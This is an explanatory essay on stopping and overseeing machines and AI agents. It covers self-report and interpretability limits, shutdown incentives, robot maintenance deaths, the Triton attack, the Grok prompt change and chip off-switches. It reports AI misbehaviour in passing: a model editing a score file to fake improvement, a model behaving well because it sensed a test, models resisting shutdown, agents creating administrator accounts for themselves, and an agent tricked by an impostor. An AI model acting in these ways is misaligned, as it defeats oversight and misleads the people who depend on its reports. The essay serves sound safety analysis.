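Other researchers have found similar abilities in models with downloadable weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model. Both often detected an injection, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for one model and 50 for the other. But they frequently named the wrong concept, often "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a reason. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injection and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms in different layers, so such a model can correctly report an injection but misidentify the concept.

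*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can tell an internal change from an odd instruction. The researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often classed these prompts as injections when the only options were "injected thought" and "nothing". When there was a third option for a manipulated prompt, both models still failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. Llama favoured the injection answer, and Qwen favoured "nothing".

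The operator should remove an invoice that contains a hidden instruction, but she should replace the model if the model itself is damaged. An alarm that can't distinguish these cases still gives her a reason to investigate, starting with the input because it is easier to check. The result may not apply to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because its internals are not public. In a separate experiment by Lindsey, Claude models could often report an injected concept and still copy out the sentence they were reading, so they could distinguish the concept from the text to some extent.

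Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict facts about their own processing. In one, a model had to predict how strongly it would hold to a fact it had learned, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B chose the correct category out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the two names involved, and none of the model's later processing, was right 50% of the time, so the model's report about itself was no more accurate than an outside prediction.

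A model's ability to detect concepts injected into its activations depends heavily on training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that before its final stages of training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished model detected 10.8% of injections at one setting, with no false alarms. Removing the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. In 1,000 runs, 100 of them with injections, that would mean 64 correct alarms and 66 false ones. A small trained adjustment worked better, raising detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training set without increasing false alarms.

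This last result is the best evidence that self-reports could become useful. But it concerns patterns that researchers inject, and an ordinary fault, such as relying on old files, may leave no unusual pattern to detect.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The employee might read there that the agent chose last year's file because it came first in the folder. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. They can't observe the match directly, so they look for signs that it has failed:

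- They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has omitted something that mattered.
- They ask two opposite questions, for instance whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. If the model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument did not produce its answer.
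- They cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on those steps.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That test used only one kind of hint, a prompt that favours a particular answer. Other work in the review found that reasoning can look faithful while omitting key factors, and that the problem varies sharply between model families.

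Written reasoning is a good source of leads for an operator. If it mentions last year's file, she can open the file and check, but she can't rule the file out just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. She also shouldn't restart the payments just because the reasoning looks sound.

### Reading words that the model has not written

An operator with access to a model's internals can also measure them without asking the model anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculate which change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They average the result over 1,000 texts so that it doesn't depend on one context. The lens turns the activations at any moment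 into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to produce, even if it never produces them.

Researchers tested whether these patterns affect what the model reports by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one trial, the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Over many such trials, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

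They then split a fuller representation of each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the rest in 5%, even though the readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. A model's reports therefore seem to draw on a small portion of its internal state, and a fault elsewhere could change its behaviour without affecting its reports.

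Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which a model's report did not match its behaviour. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who relied on its answer would have wrongly expected it to continue in French.

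The lens can also pick up problems that a model's output hides. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As it entered the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". An operator who sees this should inspect the file but not treat the word as proof, because an agent that checks invoices for fraud might produce similar readings while doing its job properly.

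A clean reading is weaker evidence than one that shows a problem, because the lens is imperfect, as Anthropic acknowledges. It covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some abstract concepts may not appear at all. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readings are mostly noise.

The lens also revealed a weakness in behavioural tests. In a staged scenario designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into misconduct, the model behaved well, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes misbehaved. A company that had seen only the good behaviour would have overestimated how well the model might behave when nothing suggested a test.

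### How a robot can learn to avoid being stopped

A machine that learns from experience may also learn from people stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to numerical rewards. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outside work more.

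In Orseau and Armstrong's solution, the shutdown temporarily takes over the robot's choice of action, as if the robot had decided to go back inside, rather than acting as an outside event that happens to it. Whether the robot still learns to avoid the yard then depends on its learning algorithm.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After an action, both update its estimate with the reward just received plus the value of the next step. Q-learning uses the best next step available, even if the robot did something else. Sarsa uses the step the robot actually took. Suppose walking out to the yard earns 0, and the robot then either carries in a box for 1 or, if someone interrupts it, returns empty-handed for 0. With interruptions on half the trips, and future rewards counted in full, the value of walking out is:

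- with Q-learning, 0 + 1 = 1, so the robot keeps going out;
- with Sarsa, 0 + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5, so it stays inside and sorts boxes.

A robot using Sarsa would stop going to the yard once people interrupted more than 40% of its trips. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change. After an interruption, the modified method calculates the value from the step the robot would have chosen itself, which brings the value back to 1. They prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa both eventually behave as if nobody will interrupt them again.

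The proof applies only if the reward is correct and the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. To allow this, the button takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards 100% as the robot learns. The robot would therefore sometimes ignore the button early in training, which would be unacceptable for a factory's emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Companies commonly train language models with such methods.

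A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong mention a machine that people switch off at two every morning. It should put down its load beforehand, and they suggest that getting it to prepare may need a completely different solution.

### What Thornley's theorems show

An agent that plans ahead and knows about its off switch might try to influence the switch even if it has never been stopped. The philosopher Elliott Thornley analyses such agents in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), which Perez cites. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the switch, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. His three theorems show why these requirements conflict.

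The theorems assume conditions that seem harmless. Roughly, the agent can compare any two outcomes, either preferring one or finding them exactly equal. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The theorems show that such an agent will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even if it has to give something up to do so.

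As a simplified example, suppose the payment agent values being shut down now exactly as much as staying on and making 10 correct payments. If it cares about its job, it prefers making 11 payments to making 10, so it also prefers making 11 to being shut down. It therefore has a reason to keep people away from the button when it expects to make 11 payments, and a reason to get the button pressed when it expects to make only 9. To be indifferent in both cases, it would have to value 9 and 11 payments equally, and then it would have no reason to do the job well.

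The conflict gets worse the more patient the agent is, meaning the more it values future work relative to present work. Suppose the agent does one unit of useful work a day and values each day's work at a fixed fraction of the previous day's. If the fraction is 50%, all its work after today is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 unit. At 90% the total is 9 units, and at 99% it is 99. These totals are the most the agent would sacrifice today to avoid a permanent shutdown tonight. Customers with long projects need a patient agent, which is also the kind that loses the most by being stopped.

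The theorems apply only to agents whose choices fit their assumptions, and language models' choices may not be consistent enough. Thornley proposes avoiding the theorems' conclusions by dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent could prefer 11 payments to 9 when both runs last equally long, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Developers would still have to train a model to have such preferences and check that it does.

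In some tests, AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, though the settings were contrived. Anthropic says this of one of its own scenarios. Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on the problem of machines that resist being stopped, but don't yet have a robust solution.

### Stops that work without the model's cooperation

An agent with a reason to prevent a stop also needs a way to do it. If the agent can't issue itself a new payment key or restore its network connection, revoking the key or cutting the connection works whatever the model prefers or reports. Neither Thornley's theorems nor the doubts about self-reports affect these controls, which is the best argument for placing the stop outside the machine.

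Hugging Face used such controls to stop the July intrusion without knowing its source, but the agents were still active elsewhere. To stop an agent completely, people have to know everything that is running. If a company is running 100 copies of an agent and has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. OpenAI did not shut down one last checkpoint until ten days after its monitoring tool had raised the alarm, even though it owned the computers. The agents' own account of what they have started is poor evidence, for the same reasons as any other self-report. Cloud bills, lists of issued keys and network traffic records are better evidence because other systems produce them.

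The company can also rely less on a complete list of agents by giving each agent a key that expires after an hour unless someone renews it. A forgotten copy then loses access automatically, and staff only have to know which agents they want to keep. The agents must not be able to access the system that renews the keys, since OpenAI's models had created administrator accounts for themselves.

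## Whether privileged access creates new dangers

Most maintenance and override controls create new dangers because they let people work close to a machine with some of its protections off, or change what the machine does. Either can lead to an accident, an attack or misuse. For example, a system that renews an AI agent's keys every hour lets a company cut off forgotten copies, but an intruder who takes over that system can keep a dangerous agent running.

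### Deaths during maintenance

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots. The descriptions of 24 of them (58.5%) mention maintenance. The task is given for 17 of those 24, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne does not count deaths during teaching separately.

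The true share of cases involving maintenance may be higher, because some descriptions were too short to mention what the worker was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. Layne suggests that better record-keeping may explain the difference, so the increase doesn't show that maintenance became more dangerous.

These shares also don't measure how dangerous an hour of maintenance is, because Layne had no data on hours. Fences keep people away from robots that are running automatically, so one would expect many of the deaths to happen when someone goes inside the fence. If maintenance made up 5% of the hours that people spent within reach of robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as any other hour within reach. If it made up 30%, the ratio would be about three.

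It matters more whether these workers died while using a maintenance mode properly or while working without one. Layne describes several official investigations of robot deaths, and in all of them the robot still had power because nobody had properly shut it down or locked it out. One worker died at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. Washington FACE's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) explains that strips of torn plastic wrapping often blocked the sensors of the company's driverless forklifts. A blocked forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle, according to Safety+Health's *FACEValue*. Layne reports that the man was trying to remove debris when the forklift started again and crushed him. Removing the obstacle apparently restarted the forklift, even though the worker had to stand beside it to do so.

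Robot accidents also cause nonfatal injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Accidents involving stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

### Three cells and one pendant

Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes the death of a 57-year-old maintenance technician on a welding line with three robot cells in a row. The robot in Cell 1 placed parts in a fixture in Cell 2, where four other robots welded them. The robot in Cell 3 then took them out. Doors between the cells slid down to let the robots reach through, and the program should have prevented the robots from Cells 1 and 3 from being in Cell 2 at the same time.

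Each cell had its own gate with an interlock. Workers entering Cell 2 were to select maintenance mode at a control box, wait for the robot to finish its cycle and return to its home position, then open the gate and attach a lock. The robots in the neighbouring cells would keep their power but were not supposed to move.

On the day of the accident, the fault was in Cell 3's robot:

1. The technician entered Cell 3 through its gate and picked up the robot's teach pendant.
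2. She took the pendant into Cell 2, apparently by stepping over the lowered door between the cells.
3. She stood between two of Cell 2's robots, about a foot from them, and worked on Cell 3's robot, which was reaching into Cell 2.
4. The gates of Cells 1 and 2 were still closed, with their interlocks in place, and nobody had locked out the robots in Cells 1 and 3.
5. Cell 1's robot brought in the next part and crushed her head against the fixture.

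Her pendant controlled one robot, but robots from three cells could reach where she stood. The interlocks at the gates of Cells 1 and 2 could not detect her because she had not used those gates. Locking out Cell 1 would have saved her. A sensor that detected people inside Cell 2 might also have saved her, as might a design in which opening any gate stopped every robot able to reach the connected space.

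Michigan's workplace-safety agency issued one serious citation because employees had entered the cells for minor adjustments without using lockout. The adjustments were for problems that recur often, such as worn switches and badly placed parts. If a technician has to lock out three cells each time, she has a strong incentive to skip the lockout.

In another death that Michigan State University recorded, a technician working on a line that stopped frequently entered a cell without putting his lock on the gate's key. The robot started while he was kneeling in front of a parts rack. At a third site, the university found that the teach pendants were on the far side of the cell, so workers had to cross the robot's area to fetch the control meant to protect them.

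### Why workers defeat safeguards

Workers also create their own access, for example by taping down a gate switch so the machine runs with the gate open. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, reports that a 2006 study found that more than a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed. The data are from 2004 and 2005, but safety experts in all industries say the practice continues.

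Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most cases to poor design. The safeguard makes it hard or impossible to set up the machine, find a fault or clean it, so workers come to see it as harassment. These are largely the tasks that a maintenance mode is meant to allow. A machine that has no such mode, or has one that is too slow to use, encourages workers to improvise a worse one with no speed limit or enabling device.

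Most people who work at a machine with a defeated safeguard know about it, but few feel at greater risk, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021). Yet experts attribute about a quarter of all machine accidents to defeated safeguards. Both could be true. If a third of machines have a defeated safeguard, and a quarter of all accidents would not have happened with the safeguards in place, those machines are about twice as dangerous as the rest. A worker whose chance of an accident rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 a year will probably still work for decades without one. This calculation is rough because it treats a third of safeguards as a third of machines and relies on the experts' estimate of accidents.

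Apfeld (2012), who worked on the 2006 study, recommends training and penalties for abuse, but also points manufacturers to a table for identifying in advance where workers would have a reason to defeat a machine's safeguards. Penalties alone would not remove that reason, because a technician with a jammed part would still have no convenient way to reach it.

### The key left in the programming position

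In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and gained control of a workstation that could program the plant's safety controllers. They used it to reach the controllers and try to change their software. The security company FireEye investigated the attack and described the malicious software that December, naming it Triton.

The controllers had a physical defence against this. Each had a key switch with separate positions for running and programming, and a controller in the running position should not accept a new program over the network. According to Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, someone had left the switch in the programming position, so it gave no protection against remote attackers. Leaving the key there would have saved engineers a walk each time they wanted to make a change, much as taping a gate switch saves an operator time.

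A second protection worked even if everyone forgot to turn the key. Each controller had several processors that checked one another's results. In August 2017 one of these checks failed, some controllers went into their safe state, and the plant shut down. Staff investigated the shutdown and found the malware. FireEye thought that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage.

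If the attackers' changes had passed the check, the controllers might have appeared to work normally for months and then failed to act on a real overpressure. An attacker who can reprogram the safety controller can remove the plant's automatic stop. A hard-wired relay has no program to alter, but engineers can't adjust its limits when the process changes.

### An employee and a stranger

People who already have privileged access can misuse it. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke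 company policy and bypassed the normal review process.

xAI did not publicly name the person responsible, and its account of the incident is the only detailed one. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. xAI already had a review process, but evidently the software did not enforce it. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot changes, as long as Grok is using the published text.

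In the Grok case, someone inside the company apparently had the technical means to make the change but not the authority. An AI agent may also take orders from someone who has neither. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a test of an agent on the chat service Discord. Someone other than the agent's owner changed their display name to match the owner's and made privileged requests. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent checked the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, and refused.

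The impostor then opened a private channel under the same false name. The agent could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person there, and it began preparing the privileged actions it had earlier refused. The identity check that had worked in the first conversation failed in the second because it depended on what the agent could see in each one.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would apply in every channel. They describe this as a partial remedy. The model still has to compare the sender's ID with the owner's each time, and someone who can change the standing instructions can change the owner's ID too. It would be safer for the agent's harness to compare the IDs and block privileged actions for everyone but the owner, whatever the model concludes.

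### The dispute over off-switches in AI chips

Several of these dangers come together in proposals to build off-switches into AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, wants to be able to disable chips that have been stolen or diverted to places where no inspector can go. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. Petrie's chip therefore stops by itself unless someone keeps authorising it:

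1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation it permits.
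5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as routing data.

Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks, scattered among its ordinary circuits. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's 80 billion transistors. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. An attacker with a 99.9% chance of disabling each block would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disabling all 10,000, if the attempts were independent. But a flaw in the signature method would open every block that uses it, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs.

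Nvidia had rejected the idea of built-in kill switches a month earlier, in a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. China's internet regulator had summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) links the statement to that summons. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to deny that such switches existed, as well as a security argument against them.

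In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber calls a built-in kill switch a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers". He compares it to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. He notes that medical scanners and air-traffic radar also use Nvidia's chips. As a historical example, he cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

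Petrie's blocks are neither secret nor a single point on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts them with a rival design that relies on one guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case. Reber's objection applies more directly to that design. In Petrie's design, the single point of failure is the authoriser's secret key. A thief could use it to sign unlimited licences, but the chips would then only work as they do now, with no off-switch. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. The authoriser could also stop them deliberately by refusing to sign. The Clipper Chip is an imperfect comparison, because a stolen Clipper key would have exposed private messages.

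Petrie proposes backup copies, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign. Suppose five parties each hold one part of the key, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its part and a 1% chance of having it stolen.

| Parts needed to sign | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the chips can't be licensed |
|---|---|---|
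| Any one | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any three | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

Requiring three of five parties to authorise chips is a good compromise if the parties' security is independent. It doesn't protect owners against deliberate refusal, since any three parties could stop every chip by withholding authorisation. Petrie leaves others to decide who the parties should be, but Reber's parking-brake objection depends on that choice.

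The length of a licence is also a compromise. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. But an authoriser who wants to stop a chip has to wait for its current licence to run out. With three-day licences issued one after another, the chip would stay fully usable for a day and a half on average, which is much too long if an agent is breaking into another company. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before it could work again, and if the network were down too, someone might have to bring the licences on a storage device.

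Petrie admits that new chips would take years to design and longer to replace the old ones, so the proposal suits slow problems such as smuggling better than emergencies. Petrie also admits that flaws in the blocks could disable chips in legitimate use. The proposal is for AI accelerators, whereas Reber's warning about scanners and radar would apply if lawmakers required the blocks in every Nvidia product. A hospital that used an accelerator with these blocks would still need a guaranteed supply of licences.

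### Which safeguards delay an emergency

Five common safeguards limit who can use privileged access and for how long. They don't all cost time when something goes wrong.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Does it delay an emergency? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Attackers elsewhere | Yes, if nobody authorised is on site | Someone leaves the key in the switch |
| Two-person approval | One person's mistake or misuse | Yes, until the second person answers | The second person approves without checking |
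| Expiry | Access that nobody remembers to remove | Sometimes, if it ends during a repair | People renew it out of habit |
| Visible status | Changes that others don't know about | No | A lamp that is always lit becomes part of the scenery |
| Logs | Misuse that would otherwise stay hidden | No | Nobody reads them, or an intruder edits them |

Showing when privileged access is active and logging its use are therefore the easiest safeguards to justify. At the Saudi plant, a control-room alarm that sounded whenever a safety controller's key was in the programming position might have prompted someone to turn it back. A log can show xAI which account altered Grok's instructions and when, but it can't undo the change. The log is reliable only if that account can't edit it.

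Two-person approval works only if the second person makes an independent check. OSHRC's *Decision and Order*, from the US commission that reviews workplace-safety cases, concerns an accident at a car-parts factory run by Ajin. A sensor fault stopped a machine in a robot cell, and several employees, including two supervisors, went in to find the cause. The company's rules required a lockout before anyone entered. A 20-year-old machine operator died in the accident, even though more senior people were present.

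Letting access expire needs particular care with physical machines. If a technician's access to a robot cell runs out after an hour, the robot should stop and stay stopped, not return to automatic mode while she may still be inside. A plant's bypass timer only sounds an alarm when it runs out, because restoring the protection in the middle of a test could cause a shutdown. Petrie's chip turns off when its licence expires, which is suitable for a stolen chip but not for one helping to run a hospital.

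In some emergencies, people need more control over the machine rather than a way to stop it. Someone may have to take over a reactor's cooling by hand, or use a broken robot's brake release to free a trapped colleague. Waiting for a second signature could be fatal. In such cases, computer administrators use break-glass access, which lets one authorised person unlock the controls immediately but alerts others and starts a review afterwards. For rescue equipment that works without power, the right safeguard may be a clear label and regular practice rather than a password.

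### Why more people can stop a machine than restart it

A good reason to think that something is wrong is enough to justify stopping a machine, but restarting it requires knowing that the fault is gone, everyone is clear of the machine, and no other protection is disabled. For example, a passer-by can see a sleeve caught in an escalator but can't tell whether the escalator's brake still works.

The consequences of misuse differ too, since reprogramming might cause a disaster, while an ordinary stop made on a false alarm may halt production for an hour. Suppose ten employees can use a control, and each has a 1% chance per year of misusing it or losing a password to someone who does. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of at least one misuse is about 9.6% a year. If two must act together, it falls to about 0.4%. For reprogramming, requiring a second person is well worth the delay.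 For an ordinary stop, waiting for a colleague could be much worse than a false alarm. If each employee has a 50% chance of being able to press the button within a minute, at least one of the ten will almost certainly be able to, while two named people will both be available only 25% of the time.

This argument is weaker when a stop affects many people or is dangerous in itself. For a balancing robot or a chemical plant, the button anyone can press should start a controlled shutdown, not cut the power. Fewer people should also be able to order a stop as its effects become more widespread. For example, anyone nearby may halt an escalator, but no single person should be able to disable every AI chip in a country.

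The case of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how differently decisions to withdraw a model and to restore it can proceed. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down after the government ordered it to. The government pointed to a known way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding, and Anthropic disputed that the order was justified. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the known method.

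Strict control over restarting protects people only if the machine has stopped. MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot* describes a Michigan worker who climbed onto a moulding machine in 2001, apparently to look for tools. Restarting the machine required a deliberate action from outside the guarded area, though not a manager's approval. But it was already running in automatic mode, and no fence or sensor covered the space where the robot moved. Requiring a manager's approval to restart would not have helped him, but a barrier around the robot might have.

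A company could let any employee in a chat channel pause an AI agent working there, but require that commands to resume work or change the agent's instructions come from the owner's verified account. An impostor using the owner's display name could then interrupt the agent's work but not redirect it.
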